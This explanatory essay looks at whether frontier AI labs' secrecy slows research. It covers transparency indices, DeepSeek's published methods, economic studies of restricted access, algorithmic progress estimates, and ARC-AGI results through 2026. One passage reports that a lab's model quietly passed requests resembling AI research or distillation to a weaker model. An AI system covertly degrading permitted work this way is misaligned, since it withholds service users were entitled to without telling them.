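Labs usually publish a system card or model card with each major model. The card describes what the model can do, which dangers the lab tested for and what the lab did about them. OpenAI included a long one in the GPT-4 report. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly, but the cards sometimes come late and contain little detail. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a card, then published a simplified six-page one three weeks later. Fortune had earlier reported that OpenAI's card for its Deep Research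 tool also came weeks late.

Even a model card released on time doesn't replace the papers Chollet wishes labs still published. A reader might learn from the card that a model refuses to help make weapons, for example, but not how the lab taught it to reason.

Labs also publish research on safety and on interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its answers. They have less reason to keep this work secret, because a rival's safer model does them little commercial harm and may prevent a scandal that would hurt the whole industry. Some of this work is useful well beyond safety, since interpretability methods can also help researchers improve a network.

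Scientific results are the other large exception. DeepMind made AlphaFold's technology freely available after using it to predict the structures of nearly all known proteins. Google could share a protein model without helping anyone build a rival chatbot. But in July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. If the lab does less such science, it will have less to share, whatever its publication rules.

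### How far has openness fallen?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure openness, scores companies on 100 pieces of information they could disclose about their main model and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025. Among the large companies, Meta lost 29 points that year and OpenAI lost 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, and the use and effects of their models.

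The fall in the average is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions in 2025 and added companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. The rise in 2024 also came partly from a change of method, since the organisers had begun asking companies to send in reports and many disclosed new facts when asked. The new questions could easily account for a drop of 2 or 5 points, but Meta's 29-point drop is harder to explain that way. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, which scores well, disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

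The index is also only loosely about research. Just 34 of its 100 items concern data, computation and the other inputs to a model, and many of the rest cover things like rules for users. A company could therefore raise its score considerably without publishing anything that helps another researcher. IBM scored 95, the highest ever, but few people would look to IBM for the methods behind the most capable models.

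OpenAI's ranking in the index still fits poorly with Chollet's claim that the company closed the field in 2023. Six companies appear in all three editions. Among them, OpenAI ranked second for openness in October 2023, seven months after the GPT-4 report, ahead of Google and Anthropic. By 2025 it had fallen to second-to-last.

A count of each lab's papers over time would be a more direct test, but nobody appears to have published one. Sifted, citing figures from the search company Zeta Alpha, reports that DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) states that publishing by technology companies has since dropped, but gives no numbers. A count could also mislead, because DeepMind's stricter rules target strategic work on generative AI. DeepMind could publish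 as many papers as ever and still withhold the ones rivals most want to read.

### The Open Frontier meeting

Some researchers have begun to organise against the trend. On 30 June 2026, the Laude Institute held a one-day meeting in San Francisco, called Open Frontier, for researchers, executives and academics. Andy Konwinski, the institute's co-founder, told them that control of AI was being "pulled back behind closed doors" because of decisions by people like those in the room. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, reported that attendees kept returning all day to the worry that a few closed labs have too much of the talent, computing power and data. The labs do not appear to have answered publicly, so the closest thing to a reply is Hassabis's "understandable" from that January.

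Konwinski is putting $100 million of his own money into open research, and by June the institute had given grants to 15 teams. According to Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, he also tries to persuade academics not to join the big companies at all. The pay gap makes that hard. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that the labs now pay more than ten times what universities do, up from two or three times a decade ago. Konwinski also has a commercial interest in open research, since the two companies he co-founded benefit when other people's models and methods are freely available. Some lab insiders evidently sympathise with him, because the institute's board includes Jeff Dean of Google.

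By then critics were also worried about access to the models. When Anthropic released its Fable model in June 2026, Heath reports, it quietly passed some requests to a weaker model, including those that looked like AI research or distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). Konwinski objected that a single company had felt entitled to decide who could use such a basic capability. In 2020, outside researchers could read how GPT-3 worked, even though they didn't have its parameters. Under a restriction like Anthropic's, they can neither read how the best model works nor fully use it for their research.

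### What Chinese labs publish

Chinese developers are the main exception to the growing secrecy of frontier labs. The best example is DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 with a detailed account of the architecture, the training process and the computing time used, about 2.8 million chip-hours. The table compares what developers published about four well-known models.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
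|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 540 billion | Withheld | 671 billion |
| Architecture | Described | Described | "Transformer-style" | Described |
| Training data | Main sources and amounts | Main sources and amounts | Public and licensed data | Amount, but little on sources |
| Computation | Given | Given | Withheld | Given |
| Model available to download | No | No | No | Yes |

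DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, a month later, went further than most papers from before 2023. It explained how DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train the model, and described two approaches that had not worked. One was to reward individual steps of reasoning. The other was a tree search like AlphaGo's, which explores many possible continuations before choosing one. Reports of failures like these help people looking for alternatives to today's LLMs avoid a dead end or spot a mistake in how someone else tried an idea.

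Yet DeepSeek does badly on the transparency index. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, the three most influential companies that let people download their main models, averaged only 30 points in 2025, below the average for all companies. This is partly because the index covers much more than engineering, including where the data came from and how people use the model. It is also partly because DeepSeek and Alibaba did not write their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the organisers had to compile them, and companies that write their own score considerably higher. A company can therefore score low and still publish very useful papers, though DeepSeek does say little about its data.

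Chinese companies were still releasing the strongest open-weight models in late 2026, but it is less certain that their papers were still as detailed. A company can release a model without describing it in detail. Meta published a long paper on Llama 3 in 2024, then released Llama 4 for download in 2025 without one. Alibaba lets people download most of its Qwen models, but it was already keeping the largest ones private in 2025.

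### Did OpenAI do this "single-handedly"?

OpenAI was the first of the big labs to stop publishing details of its models. Google described PaLM in detail a year before the GPT-4 report, but withheld the size of PaLM 2 two months after it. The Financial Times linked DeepMind's changed role to investors' fear that Google had lost its early lead to companies like OpenAI.

But Hassabis was talking about an end to open publishing while GPT-4 was still unreleased. By then, the success of ChatGPT had changed the incentives. Semafor describes a general understanding that academics who joined technology companies could go on publishing, so before ChatGPT, open research helped companies like Google hire. They also gave up little revenue by publishing, because language models earned little. Once ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use a language model, keeping the methods secret became worth far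 more than the goodwill from publishing them, and the labs could attract researchers with money.

If OpenAI had published everything about GPT-4, Google could have copied it and still had good reason to hide its own improvements. OpenAI's example probably made secrecy more respectable, since a lab that hid its methods while all its rivals published would have had more trouble recruiting. But it seems more likely to have changed when other labs became secretive, perhaps by a year or two, than whether they did.

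DeepSeek and Meta show that competition doesn't push every company towards secrecy. A company that is behind can attract users and engineers by giving its models away, and make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. If companies that are behind release their models mainly for these reasons, they will probably become more secretive as they catch up. Alibaba's decision to keep its largest models private fits this prediction.

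Safety was a real part of OpenAI's thinking before 2023. Its 2018 charter said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and it held back GPT-2 when very little money was at stake. DeepMind's ethics board had similar worries about Chinchilla. Fear of misuse is a reasonable ground for keeping a powerful model private, and fear of a race between labs is a reason to keep training methods private too. Safety concerns don't explain why DeepMind would hold back results that made Gemini look weak.

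In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A published account of that advice would make it much easier to judge how much of the secrecy was for safety. Without one, the best evidence is what people at the labs say now. Hassabis talked about dangerous technology and freeloading states in 2023, but about commercial pressure in 2026.

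## Does secrecy slow progress in AI?

Secrecy probably slows AI research somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Companies that build frontier models usually work out each other's main advances within months. Universities and small companies lose more, because they can't afford to repeat the experiments.

### How secrecy could slow research

The simplest cost is duplicated work. Suppose six labs each test one idea a month from the same list of 60, and only one of the ideas works. If they share every result, they can divide up the list and finish it in ten months. If they share nothing, they repeat each other's failures:

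| | Average wait until the first lab finds the idea | Average wait for each lab |
|---|---|---|
| Labs share every result | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Secret, each lab using its own random order | 9 months | 30.5 months |
| Secret, all labs using the same order | 30.5 months | 30.5 months |

If the labs try different things, secrecy delays the first discovery by only a few months, though the other labs wait much longer. If they all have the same hunches, secrecy greatly delays the first discovery as well. The two problems Chollet complains about therefore make each other worse, because secrecy causes the longest delays in a field where everyone thinks alike.

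Labs also hide failures, such as the attempts at ARC that Chollet complained about, but outsiders could discover that failure very easily. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel described pasting a puzzle into ChatGPT at dinner with friends and watching it get the answer wrong. Chollet recalled that people had tried GPT-3 on the public puzzles in 2020 and it scored zero. But outsiders couldn't find out whether the labs had tried anything more ambitious, such as training a large model specially for ARC, and a report on that would have been much more useful.

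Publishing the failures might also have made ARC better known. Patel's friends, though experienced researchers, had not heard of it and expected an LLM to solve it. But Chollet doubted that failures attract much interest. He said a benchmark usually becomes popular after one group makes a breakthrough and others try to beat it.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from improving a method. Someone with a good idea for making Gemini handle long documents with less compute would first have to reinvent Gemini's current method.

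Finally, fewer people can check a lab's conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. More readers might have helped settle which was right.

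Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so at least one frontier lab believes its secrets slow its rivals. Anthropic may well see this as a benefit, because it worries about AI advancing too fast to control.

### How secrecy could pay for more research

A company has less reason to pay for research if its rivals can use the results for free. Economists often associate this argument with Kenneth Arrow, who wrote about it in 1962.

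Suppose a lab must spend $500 million on experiments to find a better training method, which then earns it an extra $100 million a month until rivals catch up. If the lab publishes the method, rivals still need about three months to train a new model with it. The lab earns $300 million and loses $200 million overall, so it would not start the project if it had to publish. If secrecy extends its lead to seven months, it makes a profit of $200 million.

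If secrecy extends a lab's lead from three months to seven, it leads to extra research only on projects that need more than three months but no more than seven to pay for themselves. Secrecy speeds up progress only if that extra research outweighs the work that rivals have to duplicate. If five rivals each spend $300 million working out a method that another lab already has, the industry spends $1.5 billion on rediscovering it.

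*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that AI labs spend most of their computing budgets on experiments and that research is the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

### Genes, mice and wartime patents

The best evidence on how restrictions affect research comes from other fields, where economists have found cases in which some discoveries were open while similar ones were closed.

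Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, used different methods, so each got to some genes before the other. Celera charged companies for its data and restricted how anyone could pass it on. Its claim on each gene lasted up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene.

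Williams found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by about 20–30%. This could be misleading if Celera had happened to sequence less interesting genes, so Williams also followed the same genes over time as they became free to use. She still found an effect, and even short restrictions had lasting consequences. But in a later study with Bhaven Sampat, she found that ordinary gene patents had no such effect. So restrictions don't always hold research back, and it may matter that a patent has to describe the invention publicly.

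In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied how easier access to genetically engineered mice affected later research. The chemical company DuPont held patents on certain engineered mice and demanded rights over what scientists discovered with them. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made these mice much easier for academics to use. Murray and colleagues used a set of papers that had each introduced an engineered mouse, and compared the change in later research on the mice covered by the agreements with the change for other mice.

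Research that built on the affected mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of topics. New researchers also entered the field. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the number of new mice created after access opened up.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies more than 11,000 patent applications that the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The office lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so an invention from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. According to *Fact of the Week* (2019), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, later patents cited the secret inventions from 1945 about 15% more often than those from 1940. Some of that gap could come from differences between the inventions themselves.

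Gross also found that companies affected by the orders moved their patenting into other areas of technology, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. Gross says the shift was strongest among companies that had no part in the wartime research effort, and that some stopped patenting altogether for a while.

#### What carries over to AI?

In all three studies, people built less on a discovery when it was harder to access, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be different. But the percentages can't be applied to AI progress as a whole, because they compare restricted discoveries with unrestricted ones, and some researchers move from one to the other. Suppose there are 100 projects on Celera's genes and 100 on public genes, and restrictions lead ten projects to switch to public genes. Celera's genes would then have 18% fewer projects than the public genes (90 versus 110), even though no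 project had been lost.

AI secrets also don't last as long. Celera's restrictions lasted up to two years and the wartime orders up to five, while AI companies often copy an important method within months. Scientists could choose among tens of thousands of genes, so a small nuisance could send them to another one, but hundreds of people start trying to copy a new frontier model on the day it comes out.

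The studies are least helpful on incentives. Many of the scientists who engineered mice were academics seeking credit, so they had little to lose from easier access. Wartime inventors couldn't sell their secret inventions, which explains why companies moved to other areas. AI labs, however, choose secrecy because it makes money, which tends to draw them towards the secret work.

The mouse study is the most relevant to Chollet's claim because it links openness to variety. In Zollman's simulations, sharing less information could keep a community from settling on one idea too soon, but Murray and colleagues found that more access to research mice led real scientists to pursue more varied work. However, sharing a research tool is different from sharing results about which approach looks best, because a mouse can be used to study many questions, while news that one approach is winning pushes researchers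 towards it.

### How quickly do secret methods spread?

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and showed that the model improved with more training and more time to think. It kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published a working method for training a reasoning model.

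Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, although its number for o1 is a guess. It also mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has shown that something can be done, others are willing to put far more effort into it. OpenAI's announcement therefore revealed one of the most valuable facts, that this kind of training was worth the money.

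But measuring from the announcement understates how long the secret lasted, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released o1. In November 2023, reporters were writing about an OpenAI project called Q*, which they later linked to o1. If they were right, OpenAI had at least part of the idea to itself for a year or more.

In late 2020, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, but described only the broad outline of its design. Working from those hints, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used half the computation. DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academics published theirs. Secrecy didn't stop the academics, but they spent months working out things DeepMind already knew and still hadn't matched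 AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

#### Staff and copied answers

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, and says that researchers also gossip. California, where most of the American frontier labs are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A new employee can also tell colleagues what didn't work, which nobody can learn by studying a finished product.

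When researchers change jobs, the knowledge they carry mostly helps companies that can pay high salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Many more people move from universities to rich labs than the other way round, so the labs learn much more from academics than academics learn from them.

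Distillation lets a company copy what a model does without learning how its developer made it. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into a version of Alibaba's smaller Qwen model, using about 800,000 examples. The copy scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on a set of hard science questions, compared with R1's 72%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's answers in the same way.

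Training on another model's answers spreads abilities faster than it spreads knowledge of how to build them. A company that trains on Claude's answers may catch up in coding without learning how Anthropic taught Claude to code, so it can't easily improve on the method. The company also depends on Anthropic to keep releasing its best models.

#### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is another way to judge how quickly ideas spread. *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch AI's estimates of this lag, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives one from the British government's AI Security Institute.

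| Published | What the test covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Hacking (AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

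The later tests covered narrower skills, so these numbers don't show that the lag is growing. The four-month estimate is an average since January 2026, and Epoch AI says the gap in ability was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to do well on tests they have seen. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, put the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones.

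The lag also changes as new methods appear. *Are open models catching up*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which a frontier lab makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The LessWrong analysis found the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

The lag is only a rough guide to how long secrets last. Chinese developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading American labs, so their models would lag behind even if they knew everything those labs know. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But training on a closed model's answers can make developers seem to know more than they do.

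Still, with a lag of months, duplicated work delays labs less than in the six-lab example. If every lab could copy the successful idea four months after the first one found it, the average wait would fall from 30 months to 13 or less. But copying doesn't eliminate the need for experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computation for experiments than for training their final models. Some of those experiments are original, but others presumably repeat what American labs have already done.

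Knowledge of failed ideas spreads much less easily than knowledge of successful ones, because a new product shows everyone that an idea worked. Other labs learn what failed only when staff move between labs or when a lab occasionally publishes a candid paper, such as DeepSeek's on R1.

### Has algorithmic progress slowed since the labs closed up?

If secrecy had badly damaged research, training methods might have improved more slowly after 2023. Researchers measure this improvement by how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same performance. A method that needs a third of the computation counts as a threefold gain.

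In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the computation needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The estimates for language models are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many tests into one scale to compare old and new models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, looks at which model reached each level of ability with the least computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these results with others, including an earlier study that Ho led.

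| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Image recognition | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho's earlier study, 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Combined benchmark scores, cheapest models only | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

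Insiders also describe fast progress. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable at the time, with under 10²⁶ operations. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because labs need a great deal of computing power to test new algorithms.

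This evidence makes a dramatic slowdown after 2023 unlikely. It doesn't show that progress sped up from 1.7 times a year to 60 times, because the estimates measure different things.

#### Why the estimates are not comparable

Recognising photographs and answering questions are different tasks, and there is no reason why efficiency should improve at the same rate in both. The language-model studies also cover different stages of training. Ho's earlier study covered only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, while the later ones include some of the gains from further training.

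Better data can be mistaken for better algorithms. Epoch AI points out that if algorithms improved tenfold each year, they would have improved a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly six years later, although the two designs aren't that different. Developers now choose training text much more carefully and use text written by other models. When a small model learns from a larger one, researchers usually count only the small model's computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computation, but training it required the original model.

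This matters most for MIRI's estimate, which tracks the cheapest model at each level. These models often benefit from copying better ones, so a high rate partly reflects how quickly abilities spread from the leaders rather than how quickly the leaders make discoveries.

The gain from an idea can also depend on the size of the model. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network when both used 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of over 20,000 times, but this is a huge extrapolation, since none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸. If it is even roughly right, companies make models more efficient relative to the old design just by making them bigger.

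Most of that gain came from two advances, the transformer and the Chinchilla method for balancing a model's size against its training data. Google and DeepMind had published both by 2022. Some of the rapid progress measured since 2023 may therefore be a delayed benefit of open research. If such advances have become rarer since, estimates like these might not show it for years.

Secrecy also makes measurements of AI progress less accurate. Outsiders have to guess how much computation closed models used, and Kaplan says public guesses for Claude have typically been too high. Anyone who relies on those guesses will attribute too much of that progress to computation and too little to algorithms.

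The labs have recently released a little more information. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well the company's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. They wanted to discuss using these scores to limit how fast labs advance. The charts could also help outsiders track progress, but they don't show how either company achieved it.

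#### What openness might have added

Even a perfect measurement of progress wouldn't show how fast the field would have moved if the labs had kept publishing. Since 2019, the labs have hired many more researchers and bought much more computing power, which should have sped up progress regardless of secrecy's effect. So progress could be faster than before but still slower than it would have been with openness.

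The estimate is also too uncertain to show a moderate effect. Suppose openness would have raised the yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to ninefold. Over three years, that would have made models more than three times as efficient as they are now. But both yearly gains fall well within Ho and colleagues' range of 2 to 50, so nobody could tell the difference from the data.

Kaplan's statement makes secrecy look more important. If better methods are behind most of the improvement in the labs' models, the labs are withholding what other researchers would find most useful. Publishing those methods wouldn't have helped others much if the improvement had come mainly from buying more chips.

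### Why universities and small companies lose more

When a frontier lab hears that a rival has made an advance, it can hire people who worked on the advance and run hundreds of experiments to reproduce it. The lab can also read every paper that universities publish, while a university group has to rely on what companies choose to release.

Academics can still do some useful work with limited computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in the first stage of training for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation each took to develop. About half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which a university can afford. But among those that needed substantial computation, the amount required doubled every year.

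Barnett could make this list only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their models in detail. The list may understate the cost of the methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret.

The bigger problem for academics is finding out which ideas keep working in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A university group can test a new idea on a small model but not on a large one. The frontier labs may already know that the idea fails in a model a thousand times larger, and the group could spend two years on it without finding out.

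Open-weight models partly make up for this secrecy. Researchers can examine them, train them further and test new ways of using them, even if they are several months behind the best closed models. But changing the first stage of training means training a new model from scratch, so a finished model is of little use for testing a new design.

Labs could publish their methods after a delay, which would help academics without giving up much of the labs' lead. If rivals usually catch up within a year, a lab that publishes a successful method after a year tells them little they don't know, while university researchers still learn a lot. Chollet and Knoop used a similar compromise in their ARC competition. Contestants could keep their ideas to themselves while it was running, but had to publish their solution or paper to collect the prize money, so that everyone could start the next year from the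 best work so far. This compromise would be harder to apply to failures, because a lab's rivals may still not know about a dead end several years later, which gives the lab a reason to keep it secret for much longer than a success.

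## What happened on Chollet's own test of general intelligence?

Systems built on LLMs passed all three versions so far of ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzle tests, scoring at least 87% on each by December 2026. These scores are weaker evidence against his view that LLMs lead away from AGI than they appear, because the systems also try out many solutions, check them and adapt to each puzzle, which is much of what he had said LLMs lacked.

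### The puzzles, and what they were supposed to prove

Each task in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog about a puzzle that OpenAI's o3 model got wrong, in a test that used about $1,900 of computing per puzzle. The grid contains single blue squares and coloured rectangles. The solution, which Willison thought was obvious, is to draw a line between the blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue.

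No two tasks share a rule, as Case and Danger explain, so memorising rules doesn't help. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same. Most people can solve most of the tasks, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

On the day of Chollet's podcast interview in June 2024, ARC Prize (2024), the organisation he and Knoop set up to run their contest, announced the contest with the words "AGI progress has stalled." It cited the best ARC score, which had risen only from 20% in 2019 to 34%, while AI quickly reached human level on most other benchmarks. It said that scaling up LLMs would not enable them to learn new skills, and that this would take new architectures or algorithms that learn at test time (while working on a new problem).

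The announcement also repeated Chollet's wider complaint that LLMs had drawn most researchers away from new architectures and that closed labs had made the discovery of AGI less likely. The contest was meant to remedy this. In *The ARC Prize*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Knoop, however, the host "respectfully" disagreed that progress had stalled.

### o3 and the first version

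Scores began to rise within months. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 55.5%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Some of the strongest entrants trained an LLM further on each puzzle, had it write programs, or did both. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that progress was "no longer stalled".

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published results for o3, a new reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM from earlier that year, had scored 5%. o3 used about 55,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra computation in the second went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The first run cost around $26 a task and the second $4,560, while people did the tasks for about $5 each.

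In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He also saw the result as support for his theory that ordinary LLMs only retrieve stored templates. He thought o3 instead searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model judging which were promising. This would be a form of program search guided by deep learning, close to the approach he had been recommending.

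Chollet said o3 differed in two ways from what he had wanted. Its "programs" were in ordinary language, so a computer couldn't simply run them and check the output. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled, so it couldn't teach itself as AlphaZero had.

Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything", which went further than the evidence. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and he admitted that he was speculating. He may have been right about o3, but DeepSeek showed with R1 a month later that a model could learn to reason at length without a separate search. His claim that nobody could have got o3's results by putting more computation into GPT-4 was better supported.

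The timing is awkward for Chollet's claim that OpenAI had set back AGI by years. Six months after he made it, the company produced what he called a genuine breakthrough. If the press reports about Q* were right, OpenAI was already working on the idea behind it in 2023, well before ARC Prize announced that progress had stalled. Secrecy may have made the field look more stuck than it was.

In January 2025, Willison quoted Chollet saying that passing the first version of ARC shows a system has some ability to adapt, but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". Critics can fairly call this a change of tone, because the contest announcement had described a solution as on the critical path to AGI. But when o3 came out, Chollet said he had repeated dozens of times that year that ARC was no proof of AGI. He also acknowledged that simple brute-force search could have solved up to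 half of the first version years earlier.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one task. To check that it was still easy for people, the organisers had members of the public try every task. At least two people solved each one, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by the end of the year Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system from the start-up Poetiq 54%. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's software has an LLM write code for each puzzle, runs the code and fixes the errors.

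### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper, describes four abilities the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, deciding what to aim for, and planning how to get there. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so a player who solves a game by trying everything gets a low score.

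At launch, ARC Prize reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." This made the gap look somewhat larger than it was. People had solved every game, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI later estimated from gameplay records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

AI scores were still terrible. The best at launch was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as The Decoder reported. A few weeks later ARC Prize went through 160 replays of two newer models, and in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* it described how they had failed, often by acting on false ideas of how a game worked. By the end of the year the picture was completely different:

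| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

#### What the two harnesses do

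A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* pointed out two problems with the official harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long record instead of dropping its oldest messages. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

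ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. With its Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, so the model keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and that this harness also makes it easier to compare models fairly.

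The Provider Adapter seems closer to the human test, though. People playing a game remember what they were thinking on earlier moves, and nobody would measure their intelligence by wiping that memory after each move. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter score is a better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discounts the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two scores because of the 37-point gap between them. The harness clearly matters, but it can't explain most of the progress. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with similar settings, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on unpublished ones about two months later. Scores with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% over the same period.

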